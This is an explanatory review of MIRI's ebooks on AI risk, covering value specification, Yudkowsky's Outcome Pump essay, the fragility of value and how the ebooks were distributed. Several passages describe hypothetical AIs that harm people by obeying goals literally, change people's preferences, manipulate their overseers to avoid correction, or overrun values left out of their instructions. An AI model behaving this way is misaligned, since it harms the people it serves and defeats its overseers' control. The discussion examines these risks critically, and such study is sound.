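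The sixth and seventh chapters, *Our Values Are Complex and Fragile* and *What, Precisely, Do We Really (Really) Want?*, apply this to machines much more powerful than a mailing program. Three of the book's examples show the difficulty, and it is easy to extend each one by trying a few repairs to the instructions.

Armstrong considers instructing a machine to fetch a person from a burning building. In a similar scene that Muehlhauser borrowed from Yudkowsky, the problem was how the rescue happened. Armstrong looks at an earlier problem, how to tell the machine what a person is, and tries describing one by limbs and other body parts.

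Suppose the machine looks for a body with a head, two arms and two legs. That description includes a corpse but excludes a living man who has lost a leg. The programmer replaces the requirement about limbs with one about a heartbeat. The machine may then bring out someone whose heart is beating but whose brain has been destroyed by smoke, because the instruction doesn't require it to hurry. The programmer next requires the brain to be exactly as it was before the fire, but nobody could meet that requirement, since remembering the fire changes the brain slightly. The programmer now has to specify which changes matter, which depends on what makes someone the same person.

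A machine told to cure cancer could get rid of it by killing everyone, because dead people do not have tumours. If the programmer forbids killing, the machine could put the whole population into a permanent coma and monitor their cells. If the programmer forbids that too, it might test hundreds of drugs on people without their consent, making most of them very ill but killing none.

The first repair, "do not kill anybody", can also be too strict. Nearly every cancer treatment carries some risk of death, so a machine that took the instruction literally might refuse to offer a drug that would save a million patients and kill one. If the programmer lets it accept a small risk, the programmer must specify how small, whether a patient's consent makes a difference, and whether failing to save someone counts as killing them. Doctors and philosophers still disagree about some of these questions.

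Telling the machine to "give people what they want" seems to avoid the need for a list, because the machine can ask people what they want. But Armstrong argues that the AI would be "compelled to change our preferences" if that was the best way to reach its goal. If someone wants a house by the sea, the machine can build one or make him stop wanting it, and the second may be easier. Muehlhauser and Helm had given a similar warning in their academic chapter.

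Suppose the programmer tells the machine to go by what people wanted on the day it was switched on. That prevents it from tampering with their wants afterwards, but it also holds a ten-year-old to her current wishes for life. People often change their minds for good reasons, such as a new friend or a convincing book, so the programmer allows changes that come from experience and honest argument. The program on the laptop never lies, so it could satisfy that condition and still talk a listener into almost anything by choosing which truths to mention. The programmer therefore needs a definition of manipulation that covers true statements.

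### Why the list gets longer

In all three examples the machine follows its instructions literally, and each new clause rules out one bad result but allows another. Part of Armstrong's explanation, which Muehlhauser also gave, is that there are too many special cases for anyone to write down.

The repairs also contain words that need defining. "Do not kill" is useful only if the machine can tell what counts as killing, and "honest argument" is no clearer than "what people want". A third difficulty is that a more powerful machine has more plans to choose from. A weak machine forbidden to kill its patients will probably do something ordinary, because it can find few other options. A very capable one searches a huge number of plans and picks whichever scores best under the rules as written. If the programmer has forbidden the worst thing she thought of, the best-scoring plan may well be something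 she did not think of.

Armstrong's examples, like Muehlhauser's thought experiment, are strong evidence against writing exceptions by hand, but weaker evidence against building a machine that learns what people want. They do not rule out a general rule that works.

A Goodreads reviewer objected in 2016 to the burning building example. He thought that defining a person by body parts was as absurd as explaining voltages and circuits to write a program that adds two numbers. A neural network learns simple features first and combines them into complex ones, so it could come to recognise a human being as a whole. A self-driving car learns from examples what it must not hit, rather than from a complete written list.

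He was right about recognition. Engineers built systems that find people in photographs without having to define people by their limbs, so the burning building is the most dated of the three examples. The other two hold up better. A machine that can recognise every patient in a hospital still needs to know how much risk it may take with them. It might learn this from examples too, but the examples would have to show which risks people accept, and people disagree about that.

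Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, if it does not care about some of the things that people care about. The other is that giving human values to a machine is especially hard, beyond the ordinary difficulty of building AI. Sotala, who had worked with Armstrong on AI predictions, was criticising Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, but the distinction also applies to Armstrong's book.

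The cancer example makes the first claim easy to believe. A machine whose only goal was to reduce the number of tumours would be dangerous for the same reason a flood is. Examples of badly worded orders are not enough to support the second claim, because the programmer who wrote them might just have used the wrong method. So Armstrong also argues that some of the missing information does not yet exist anywhere.

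### Moral philosophy as an engineering problem

A programmer who wants a machine to cure cancer safely has to decide how to compare one death with a million lives, and whether consent changes the answer. These are ethical questions, and Armstrong notes that philosophers have tried for thousands of years to define an ideal world without agreeing on one. People manage without an agreed answer because they argue and correct each other, but a machine with enormous power would act on whichever answer its programmers gave it. Armstrong concludes that people seem to need to solve "nearly all of moral philosophy" before they can program a safe AI.

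This is the most ambitious claim in the book. If it is true, the prospects are poor, since philosophers show no sign of completing an ethical theory soon. It also suggests that a machine would have to settle every moral question in advance, which isn't obvious. A good surgeon works without a complete ethical theory. She knows many ordinary cases, and when she meets a strange one she stops and asks somebody.

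A reader who reviewed the book in 2015 thought Armstrong had overlooked an easier way. If machines will exceed every human skill, they should also become better at moral philosophy and at building safe machines, so humans could leave the hard problems to them. But someone has to build the first such machine and trust it. If its goals are slightly wrong, it may be brilliant at philosophy and still use that skill to serve those goals. People who do not know the answer themselves may also have trouble telling a correct theory from a persuasive one.

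*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists ways to postpone answering the philosophical questions. An AI could learn from humans how to reason about philosophy. Humanity could pause technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or even millions of years thinking. Or programmers could make AIs corrigible, which means willing to accept correction from their users, and rely on enough users caring about getting philosophy right. None of these is easy, and a million-year pause would take extraordinary cooperation, but the first programmers would have less to solve than if they had to complete moral philosophy first.

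In his reply to a review by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Armstrong set out more modest expectations. He wanted philosophical analysis to break the problem into parts, solve some of them and show what remained unsolved. The parts include keeping an AI's goals stable and giving it a correct model of a fuzzy concept such as "human being". He also hoped that analysis would expose hidden assumptions in other people's solutions. Researchers can make progress on these tasks without first agreeing about the ideal world.

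### Ninety-nine per cent or nothing

The eighth chapter, *We Need to Get It All Exactly Right*, argues that programmers who get most human values right may still not get a world nearly as good as the one they wanted. In the LessWrong post that announced the book, Armstrong wrote that in some cases a mistake about a single value, such as consciousness, would leave people with roughly 0% of the value they had hoped for instead of 99%.

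The percentages are not measurements, but an example can show what they assume. Suppose people have exactly 100 values, each scored from 0 (entirely missing) to 1 (fully met). A machine fully meets 99 of them and leaves one at zero.

The worth of the future depends on how the scores are combined, even when the machine has done the same thing. If 99 scores are 1 and one is 0, their average is 0.99, or 99%, but their product is 0.

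Multiplying the scores would be the right rule only if no amount of the other 99 values could make up for losing any one of them, and if halving any score halved the worth of the future. Most human values do not seem to work like this. A world with no music would be poorer, but its inhabitants could still have friends, curiosity and good meals, and few people would call their lives worthless.

Consciousness is a better candidate. If nobody is there to experience the friendship or the meals, it is hard to say what is good about them. So a mixed rule may be closer to what people believe: take the average of the other 99 values and multiply it by the score for consciousness. The three rules give these results:

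| What the machine gets wrong | Average of all 100 | Product of all 100 | Consciousness × average of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music at zero, everything else met | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Consciousness at zero, everything else met | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| All 100 values met to 99% | 99% | 37% | 98% |

The mixed rule fits Armstrong's sentence, because he wrote "in some cases" and chose consciousness as his example. It does not fit his chapter title, because programmers would not have to get everything exactly right. They could be slightly wrong about every value and lose only 2% of the total, provided they included the indispensable one. Under the product rule, they would lose almost two thirds of the total from the same small errors.

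People do not agree on which values are indispensable. Yudkowsky thought boredom was one, and others might say freedom or contact with the real world. A programmer who does not know which mistakes are fatal therefore has a reason to be careful about all of them.

The arithmetic also assumes that the missing value falls to zero. This can happen even if the machine has nothing against that value. Suppose a machine manages 1,000 acres and its only goal is to grow as much wheat as possible. The owner is fond of a small wood on the land but forgot to mention it. The machine cuts down all the trees because every acre of wood is an acre without wheat. A weaker machine, or one with land to spare, might have left them standing. When resources are limited and the machine is thorough, it will tend to use up whatever its instructions leave out.

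Some values would survive anyway because others depend on them. A machine that had to keep the people now alive healthy and in touch with their friends would probably keep them conscious too, even if no programmer had defined consciousness. The danger is greatest when a machine can replace people with something that passes the same tests. A machine that counted smiling faces or contented conversations might fill the world with objects that smile and chat but feel nothing. Armstrong's 0% therefore requires an indispensable value, a definition that omits it, and a machine powerful enough to exploit the omission.

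Armstrong also writes that even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines, which means about a hundred errors in a program of a million lines. Most software is worse. Programmers tolerate this because they can release a correction later, but they could not count on correcting a machine that had learned to manipulate the people in charge of it. The error rate is less relevant to systems that learn from data, since engineers do not write most of their behaviour line by line, although these systems make many mistakes too.

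Armstrong also argues that a superintelligent machine would have to be far more moral than an ordinary human, because no human has ever had so much power. Someone who is a little selfish may cheat on his taxes or neglect his neighbours, but other people limit the harm he can do. If he ruled the world forever and nobody could remove him, his selfishness would affect everyone. The argument is persuasive for a machine with unlimited power. It is also a reason not to give any machine that much power, and several of the proposals for postponing philosophy depend on withholding it.

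### The missing experts

In his ninth chapter, *Listen to the Sound of Absent Experts*, Armstrong explains why asking an expert does not help newcomers much. He draws on the study of AI predictions that he and Sotala published in 2012.

They started with the 257 predictions in the Singularity Institute's database, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They converted ranges of years and loose descriptions of AI's arrival to single years so that they could compare the predictions. Then they looked at how far ahead the forecasters had placed AI, and whether people who worked in the field gave different answers from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

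The predicted dates for AI varied widely. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, which had already proved wrong when forecasters made it in the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of amateurs, or from the dates in predictions that had already failed. They also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and did not find that pattern.

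To explain the experts' poor showing, they drew on the work of the psychologist James Shanteau, who had studied which tasks allow people to become good judges. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem many times and soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns every morning how yesterday's forecast turned out. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years must wait 20 years to find out, and probably makes only a few such predictions in a career.

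MIRI later warned of an error in the dataset serious enough to undermine all the statistical findings. The study therefore cannot show that experts predict no better than amateurs, or that forecasters really tend to place AI 15 to 25 years away. Shanteau's point does not depend on the dataset, and neither do famous failures such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

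Even if the findings had been sound, they would have supported only part of Armstrong's argument, because they concern when AI will arrive, not whether a powerful machine would misread its instructions. Someone who is bad at predicting dates might still know a great deal about how programs go wrong. Bad forecasts also give readers no more reason to think AI is far away than to think it is near.

### What the book asks for

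The tenth chapter is a summary. In the last, *That's Where You Come In …*, Armstrong asks readers to support research on safe AI with money or their own work. A German reviewer called the whole book an entertaining appeal for donations, and meant it fairly kindly. Muehlhauser makes a similar request, but follows it with a description of utopia.

The closing request for readers to fund more expertise fits slightly awkwardly with the earlier chapters. Armstrong says at the start that people's current expertise is "far from adequate" for programming AI safely. That is a good reason to train more experts, but whether more money would help depends on which of the book's problems they would have to solve. More researchers could plausibly work out how to keep a machine's goals stable, or find a better definition of a risk that patients would accept. If they had to solve nearly all of moral philosophy,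 which people have failed to agree on for thousands of years, a donor might wonder how much a few more researchers could achieve.

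## Rationality: From AI to Zombies, 2015

MIRI released its next ebook, Yudkowsky's *Rationality*, on 12 March 2015, two days before he finished his Harry Potter story. Apple lists the ebook at 1,775 pages, about thirty-five times the length of Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*. In the wiki summary *Rationality*, Rob Bensinger, who edited the book for MIRI, counts 333 blog essays from 2006 to 2009, divided into six books. The ebook also has five supplementary essays from Yudkowsky's own website, a preface by Yudkowsky, and Bensinger's introduction to each of the six books.

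Most of the collection is about topics other than AI. In its announcement, *Rationality*, MIRI describes the central focus as applying probability theory and the sciences of mind to personal dilemmas and philosophical controversies. In *Minds*, his introduction to the third book, Bensinger calls the whole work "a book about human rationality", in which AI is useful mainly for illustrating how people think. The zombies of the title are imaginary creatures from philosophy, physically identical to people but with no inner experience. The title is also a pun, since Bensinger grouped the essays into twenty-six sequences lettered A to Z.

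Anyone who downloaded the ebook to learn why MIRI worried about AI would find most of the answer in two of the six books:

| Book | Subject | Part in the argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| I. *Map and Territory* | What beliefs are, and how evidence should change them | Very little |
| II. *How to Actually Change Your Mind* | Why people defend what they already believe | Explains the appeal of a single grand principle |
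| III. *The Machine in the Ghost* | Evolution, goals and words | The essays on evolution and on wishes |
| IV. *Mere Reality* | Physics, science and consciousness | Very little |
| V. *Mere Goodness* | What people value | *Value is Fragile* and the essays leading up to it |
| VI. *Becoming Stronger* | Yudkowsky's old mistakes, and how groups can reason better | How he changed his mind about AI |

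### What the editing changed

In his preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky lists five mistakes he made in the original essays. The largest was explaining a way of thinking without working out how readers could practise it. He also chose grand, abstract problems over everyday ones, wrote too much about belief and too little about action, and organised the essays badly. Finally, he was openly contemptuous of ideas he thought stupid, such as homeopathy, and says he would now write more courteously.

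The bad organisation was the only problem that was easy to fix. In September 2013 MIRI had posted *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook* to ask forum readers which essays it should add, move or remove. Bensinger then reordered the material, rewrote a little of it and included 58 essays that had never belonged to a named sequence. Four of the twenty-six sequences were almost entirely new groupings.

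The effect is easiest to see around the essay on wishes, number 150 in the LessWrong Wiki's contents list for *The Machine in the Ghost*. Yudkowsky posted it on the blog on 24 November 2007. Two days earlier he had posted *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which argues that people want more from life than pleasant feelings, and *Leaky Generalizations*, about rules that usually hold but have unlisted exceptions. In the ebook, *Leaky Generalizations* still comes just before the essay on wishes. A few essays earlier, Bensinger placed *Ghosts in the Machine*, from June 2008, in which Yudkowsky criticises people who imagine that a sensible little person inside the computer will read the code and overrule any silly instructions. The essay on happiness moved to the fifth book, so a newcomer reading in order reaches it about a hundred essays after the one on wishes.

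Bensinger also changed some titles. *Optimization and the Singularity* became *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the same substitution Muehlhauser had made in his own book's title. In his introductions, Bensinger is more cautious about AI than Yudkowsky is in the essays. He writes that very little is known about when anyone might invent generally intelligent software, and that researchers were still debating Yudkowsky's views. He refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an overview of the subject.

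MIRI called the result a "more accessible long-form introduction", which is fair compared with a blog archive, but the book was still hard to start. In the preface, Yudkowsky mostly apologises for faults in essays that a newcomer has not read yet, including his taste for abstract examples. Bensinger's opening introduction then uses an abstract example, drawing balls from an urn that holds seventy white and thirty red ones.

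### Preparing the reader

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought they had found the one rule that would make a superintelligent machine safe. A reader's summary, *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), suggests that he had to write the sequences on evolution, purposes and "affective death spirals" before he could answer them. In an affective death spiral, someone who likes an idea keeps finding new merits in it, and each merit makes them like it more. A person who decides that happiness is all that matters can redescribe friendship, courage and art as sources of happiness, until every example seems to confirm the theory.

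The second book warns against this habit, and the fifth begins with failed theories of value. In *Ends*, Bensinger describes the history of moral philosophy as littered with dead principles. He lists safe AI as one reason to want a usable account of human goals, along with building institutions and choosing a charity. These warnings and examples may make readers suspicious of their own favourite rule, but they can't show that the rule is wrong, since people can be just as enthusiastic about a correct idea.

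Yudkowsky's essays on evolution present natural selection as a real example of a process that finds ingenious solutions without sharing any human purpose. He compares it to "water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent". In *Evolution As Alien God*, he observes that people who can recite that evolution has no mind still picture a helpful spirit that tries to improve each species. In *An Alien God*, he responds with cases where such a spirit would have acted differently. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A quick, painless death would not harm the species, because these elephants will not reproduce anyway. Natural selection cannot favour such a death for the same reason, because genes for a gentle death leave no more copies than genes for a slow one. Certain wasps paralyse their prey with a sting that does not relieve pain, and their larvae then eat the prey alive.

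*Thou Art Godshatter* uses evolution to explain why human values are so varied. Natural selection depends only on how many copies of a gene reach later generations. But prehistoric brains could not have worked out which actions would spread their genes, so selection produced brains that enjoyed things that usually went along with having descendants, such as sugar, sex, status, company and finding things out. Yudkowsky writes that one pure goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People later invented contraception, which let them keep having sex without producing descendants.

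This explains how complexity of value could have arisen. If human desires accumulated one at a time as rough substitutes for something else, nobody should expect them to share a single theme. A short summary of them could still exist, because a haphazard process can sometimes produce a simple result, but anyone who claims to have found one has the burden of proof.

The twenty-eight essays on words come after the wishes in the third book and before the essays on value in the fifth. They include *Taboo Your Words*, which recommends the same party game that Muehlhauser used for the word "intelligence". People learn a word like "bird" from examples and recognise new birds by their overall resemblance to the old ones. A definition lists only a few features, such as wings and feathers, and works because things with those features usually have the other features of birds too. A powerful machine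 could produce things that have the listed features and none of the rest. In *Magical Categories*, in the fifth book, Yudkowsky applies this to AI, warning that a machine taught a category from examples may draw the boundary where its makers never intended.

### The mother in the burning building

Muehlhauser borrowed his burning-building example from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which Yudkowsky explains more exactly how the Outcome Pump works. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time whenever something other than the user's specified outcome happens. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, he sees heads. The pump breaks no laws of physics, and if a request is too unlikely, it suffers a mechanical failure instead.

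When the user sets a simple target, the pump discards every future that misses it. The futures that remain keep their odds relative to one another. So for any future that meets the target:

P(future | target) = P(future) / P(target)

Here P(future) is the chance of that future without the pump, and P(target) is the combined chance of all the futures that meet the target. P(future | target) is the chance of that future with the pump running, which is zero for any future that misses the target.

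As an invented example, suppose that without the pump there is a 0.5% chance that someone rescues the mother alive, a 1.5% chance that the gas main explodes and throws her body clear, and a 98% chance that she is still inside when the fire burns out. The user asks for her to be outside the building. The first two futures qualify, and their chances add up to 2%. The chance of a rescue is now 0.5 / 2, or 25%, and the chance of the explosion is 1.5 / 2, or 75%.

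| How the night ends (invented numbers) | No pump | "Outside the building" | "Outside and alive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued alive | 0.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Body thrown clear by an explosion | 1.5% | 75% | 0% |
| Still inside | 98% | 0% | 0% |

The explosion is the more likely result only because it was already three times as likely as a rescue, not because the pump exploits a loophole in the wish. If a rescue had been three times as likely as an explosion, the same careless wish would bring her out alive three times in four.

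Asking for her to be outside and alive rules out the explosion but still allows many different outcomes. Suppose the 0.5% consists of a 0.1% chance that she comes out unhurt and nobody else suffers, a 0.25% chance that she comes out badly burned, and a 0.15% chance that she comes out unhurt but a fireman dies. With the target "outside and alive", these become 20%, 50% and 30%. If the user adds that she must be unhurt, the second outcome is ruled out and the other two rise to 40% and 60%. The added condition doubles the chances of both the ending he wanted and the fireman's death.

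Each repair in this example raises the chance of the good ending, from 5% to 20% to 40%, and one more condition, about the fireman, would make it certain. This is only because the example has four ways for her to get out. Yudkowsky asks about many others. Would it be acceptable if the family dog died while fetching help? What if the person who died was a convicted murderer, or if saving her meant losing every copy of a Bach fugue? What if a monster carried her to safety and the fright never left her? Most people can answer at least some of these questions when they hear them, but they cannot tell in advance which answers will be needed that night.

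He compares the growing list to a calculator whose programmer types in every sum separately. The method fails because the programmer records answers instead of whatever produces them. Yudkowsky accepts that a complete description of someone's judgments must exist, since a brain is finite. He measures its size by Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all those judgments. He claims that this program, though finite, is long. This is a precise version of the thesis that Muehlhauser and Armstrong explain with bicycles and cancer cures.

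Yudkowsky's conclusion that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality" seems too strong given the formula, because dividing by P(target) can never make a future more than 1 / P(target) times as likely as it was. If someone wishes for a coin to land heads, P(target) is one half, so nothing becomes more than twice as likely. A one-in-a-million gas explosion rises to at most two in a million. The mother had only a 2% chance of getting out, so everything that satisfied the wish became fifty times as likely, including the explosion. Short wishes are dangerous when they ask for something that would hardly ever happen by itself, which is also when people would most want such a device.

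### A score instead of a target

The pump cannot process English, so the user in the essay shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. This is riskier than setting a simple target. The chance of a reset now falls as her distance from the centre grows. Each future's new probability is its original probability multiplied by the chance that the pump keeps it, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

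Suppose the pump keeps one run in a million if she is still inside, one in 10,000 if a rescuer has led her across the street, and one in 100 if the explosion has thrown her over the rooftops. With the same starting chances as before, the probability of an explosion is now 99%. The chance of a rescue falls to 0.33%, below the 0.5% she had without the pump. Under the simple target, a body outside the door and a body three streets away were equally good, but this score rewards every extra metre, and an explosion moves her farther than a rescuer does.

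The pump's Regret Button gives much less protection than it seems to. In Muehlhauser's retelling, the user survives his first wish and tries again. In the original, he reaches for the button and a burning beam falls on him. The pump's makers had set the probability of a reset to nearly 1 for any future in which someone presses the button, so the user never sees himself press it. The remaining futures are those in which he is content and those in which he is horrified but cannot reach the button, and the pump treats both alike. A machine that counted complaints could similarly mistake an unconscious customer for a satisfied one.

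Yudkowsky also explains why the wish had sounded safe. People hardly ever consider plans that they would find appalling, so someone who hears "get my mother out" never thinks of blowing up the house. He gives an example from biology, where some early researchers expected that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. According to Yudkowsky, when experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals ate one another's young, especially immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves. Even if the experiment was less clear-cut than he describes, cannibalism does keep a population small, and they had not considered it.

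### When the whole future is at stake

*Value is Fragile*, from January 2009, is about the whole future rather than the wish essay's one family on one night. Yudkowsky expects the future to contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the ways people correct their own morality. Muehlhauser had already relayed the essay's most memorable examples, such as the mind without boredom.

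The essay is less useful to a newcomer than those examples suggest. Yudkowsky says that his claim relies on about 75% of his blog posts, that summarising them would take more than a day, and that he will assume his audience has read them. Muehlhauser quoted the conclusion in a short book without this background. The long ebook includes the background, but someone reading in order reaches this essay more than 120 essays after the one with the burning building.

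Much of the essay answers people who think it narrow-minded to want the future to keep human values. They imagine a galaxy of strange beings who find meaning in their own way, and see no reason to object. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, but points out that a love of variety and discovery is itself a human value. A machine built to maximise paperclips would lack that value, and would fill the galaxy with paperclips instead of strange beings.

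Yudkowsky also considers the hope that a superintelligence would notice that its goal was stupid and change it. To do so, it would need some standard by which the goal was stupid, but a paperclip maximiser judges every plan, including a plan to change its goals, by the number of paperclips. Another hope is that every successful mind must have something like boredom, because trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky replies that it is useful only up to a point. Someone who will eat in the same town for a thousand evenings, and wants only the best possible dinner each night, should first try a number of restaurants and then go to the best one every remaining evening. Most people would find this dreary, because they enjoy novelty for its own sake.

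These replies work well against the idea that any intelligent future would be a good one, but they are less convincing as support for the "in detail" part of his claim. Creatures with no sense of music, or with a quite different kind of friendship, might still lead lives worth living, and Yudkowsky agrees that a good future could be full of beings he would never understand. He shows that a good future needs some of the things humans value, but not how closely they must match the human versions.

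A popular comparison in the wiki article *Complexity of value* likens values to a phone number, since dialing nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend. Telephone companies design numbers so that every digit matters, but whether values are like that is the question in dispute. *On the fragility of values* distinguishes leaving a value out from adding an unwanted one. If a machine had the full set of human values and a small extra goal as well, the world it made could still be good, so values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. One commenter objected that leaving a value out need not be fatal either, since the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without anyone aiming to.

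The philosopher William MacAskill revived the idea in *Better Futures* (2025), which has a section called "Eutopia is fragile" (a eutopia is a truly good future) and treats value as the product of several factors. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a later essay in the same series, warns against concluding that great futures are therefore very unlikely. Hardly any of the ways to shape a piece of metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Fragility means that few possible futures are great, but how often people reach one also depends on how well they aim for it. The Outcome Pump, by contrast, does not aim at the user's unspoken wishes at all.

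### From the pump to a machine

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the blog version of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to point out that its central example, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI. He wrote that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and so how complicated a machine's goals would have to be. The note was part of a dispute about whether MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people. But the difference between the pump and an AI also matters to readers of the ebook, because the pump lacks several things that an intelligent machine might have.

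The device in the wish essay has no understanding, so it cannot know that the user loves his mother and ignore the fact. A machine capable of rescuing her probably would know, and might also know that he would rather the fireman lived. For the story to apply, that machine must have an incomplete goal and act on it despite knowing what the user wants. The essay gives a reason to think that any goal people write down will be incomplete, but not that a machine's goal must be whatever somebody wrote down. Another article, *Complexity of value*, points out that if the right thing were simple, programmers might still manage to specify it, even though the machine would never have chosen it unprompted.

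The pump also does not plan. It lets events happen and keeps the ones that qualify, so the 75% chance of an explosion in the example reflects how buildings burn, not what an AI would probably do. An AI has to find a way to get the woman out, and walking in may be easier than detonating a gas main. An AI that searches a huge range of plans for the one with the highest score resembles the version of the pump that rewards distance, but one that takes the first reasonable plan, or asks before doing anything unusual, resembles it only slightly.

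The pump's target is also fixed. Bensinger quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who warn in their standard AI textbook against giving a program an unchanging goal, because circumstances change and so does what people want done about them. They wanted designers to build in checks and balances. The pump's user had only one check, a button, and the pump's scoring bypassed it.

The essays on evolution offer some evidence that a mind can understand a goal and still not adopt it. Biologists know exactly what natural selection favoured in their ancestors, yet they still use contraception. Yudkowsky imagines people learning about genetic fitness and asking, "Where's the fun in that?" A machine selected for helpfulness might likewise know what its makers had hoped for and want something else.

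Evolution is one case, and the process was unusually clumsy. It had no way to inspect a brain, convey what it was selecting for, or stop when people began using condoms. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a human engineer, who would have written the goal directly into the design. The engineers who later trained neural networks fall somewhere between the two. Unlike evolution, they can test and correct a system before releasing it, but they shape its behaviour with examples and rewards and cannot write its goals directly into the code.

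## How the ebooks were distributed and whom they reached, 2013–2018

MIRI offered all three ebooks on its website as pay-what-you-want downloads, and readers could choose to pay nothing. On the sale page for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, MIRI suggested a price of $2.99 and promised that all the money would fund its research. Readers could also buy the ebooks from Amazon or Apple. Apple sells Armstrong's book for $2.99, and Amazon charged $4.99 for Yudkowsky's when it came out.

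| Book | From MIRI | From a shop | Other ways to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | $0 or more, $2.99 suggested | Amazon and Apple | The book's own website |
| *Smarter Than Us* | $0 or more | $2.99 at Apple | Paperback |
| *Rationality* | $0 or more | $4.99 at Amazon | Free web edition, audiobook, later print volumes |

Each download came in EPUB format for most e-readers, MOBI for Amazon's Kindle, and PDF. Muehlhauser's files had no copy protection, and the sale page encouraged buyers to share them with friends. MIRI released *Smarter Than Us* under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy or adapt the text for non-commercial purposes if they credit Armstrong and publish any adaptation on the same terms.

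MIRI cared more about reaching readers than about making money. When Yudkowsky's book came out, a LessWrong member who wanted to recommend it to friends asked whether MIRI would lose money if none of them paid. Someone at MIRI answered that one more free download had "no cost worth considering". MIRI kept more of each payment on its own site, where PayPal took a few per cent, than on Amazon, which took 30%.

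Volunteers and small companies produced other versions. The website of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* had Swedish pages before the ebook existed. A group of Brazilians began translating Yudkowsky's book into Portuguese, and another reader offered to help with a German version. A company called Castify made the audiobook. MIRI planned to print the six parts as separate volumes, but before any appeared, one reader laid out the whole text in two columns on about 650 large pages and had a copy printed for about $12. The Center for Applied Rationality sometimes gave participants printed copies of the second part, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. In December 2018 MIRI published new print editions of the first two parts.

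### Two hours for a paperback

When MIRI announced *Smarter Than Us* in February 2014, LessWrong members asked for a paper copy. Muehlhauser told them that MIRI did not plan to make one, and pointed out that Oxford University Press would publish Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in hardback later that year. *Superintelligence* was a serious book, however, and would not suit someone who wanted 51 easy pages to give to a relative.

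One member had published three volumes through CreateSpace, a service that printed copies to order with no upfront charge to the author. MIRI already had a cover, and the member knew someone who would proofread and typeset the text in exchange for free copies. Muehlhauser replied that a print edition would mainly require staff time. Somebody would have to compare the printing services and check the comparison, which would probably take several hours. If someone he trusted had already done this, the rest would take one or two hours and would probably be worth it.

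Another member thought this was bad reasoning, arguing that if MIRI would happily use a printer after finding out that it was the best, it should be willing to use it without finding out, since the existence of a better one would not make the paperback any worse. Muehlhauser then grew more doubtful and said he was not sure that even two hours would be well spent, because MIRI had often found hidden complications in apparently free projects. He ranked the paperback as about the twentieth most important decision of his week and doubted that it was worth the time he was taking to explain it.

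The objection about printers was sound, but it did not address his point that the same two hours could be spent on something else. Settling that required an estimate of how many new readers a paperback would bring, and nobody in the discussion gave one. A paperback of Armstrong's book appeared anyway. Goodreads dates it to 1 May 2014, about ten weeks after the announcement. The forum's free advice may have supplied the research Muehlhauser said was missing.

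### What MIRI counted

MIRI reported in a review that people "purchased" *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* 1,379 times from April to November 2013, or fewer than 200 times a month. It did not say there whether the total included purchases at a price of zero, or how many of the buyers were new to MIRI. Its newsletter had 10,024 subscribers by that December, so all the purchases could have come from about one in seven of them.

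A second ebook from the same year makes it more likely that many buyers were existing followers. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was downloaded at least 1,240 times between September 2013 and the beginning of January 2014. This was a faster rate than for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, although the debate is much less suitable for beginners. If MIRI had mostly been reaching strangers, the introductory book should have done better. The comparison is rough, because the figure for *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* counts purchases over eight months, while the figure for the debate counts downloads in the first four months after release, when interest is usually highest. The debate figure also leaves out anyone who did not click through from MIRI's website.

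More people may have read Muehlhauser's book on its website, which offered all fifteen chapters free. The site had 2,336 visitors a month during 2013, about 8% as many as MIRI's main site, which had 28,613. Muehlhauser called this traffic negligible and said he had expected it. MIRI's other small sites attracted far fewer visitors, with 50 a month at one and 129 at another. The monthly figures don't show how many visitors read the book, and adding them together would count people more than once if they returned in another month.

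Muehlhauser could reach more people by writing for other websites. In late 2013 he reviewed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about the dangers of AI, for KurzweilAI, a news site about future technology. The review had about 8,500 page views within a month, more than three times the number of monthly visitors to the site for his own book. MIRI could trace at least 20 purchases of Barrat's book to the review, or one for every 425 views. A review by another MIRI employee on a different site led to at least 60. Some readers probably bought the book later without using the link, but the figures suggest that few people who read an article about AI risk go on to buy a book about it.

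### Why $7,000 is a poor guide to readership

MIRI earned about $7,000 from all ebook sales in 2014, according to a footnote in its review of that year. This was equivalent to about 0.6% of the $1,237,557 it received in donations. The footnote does not include a separate total for *Smarter Than Us*, MIRI's only new ebook that year.

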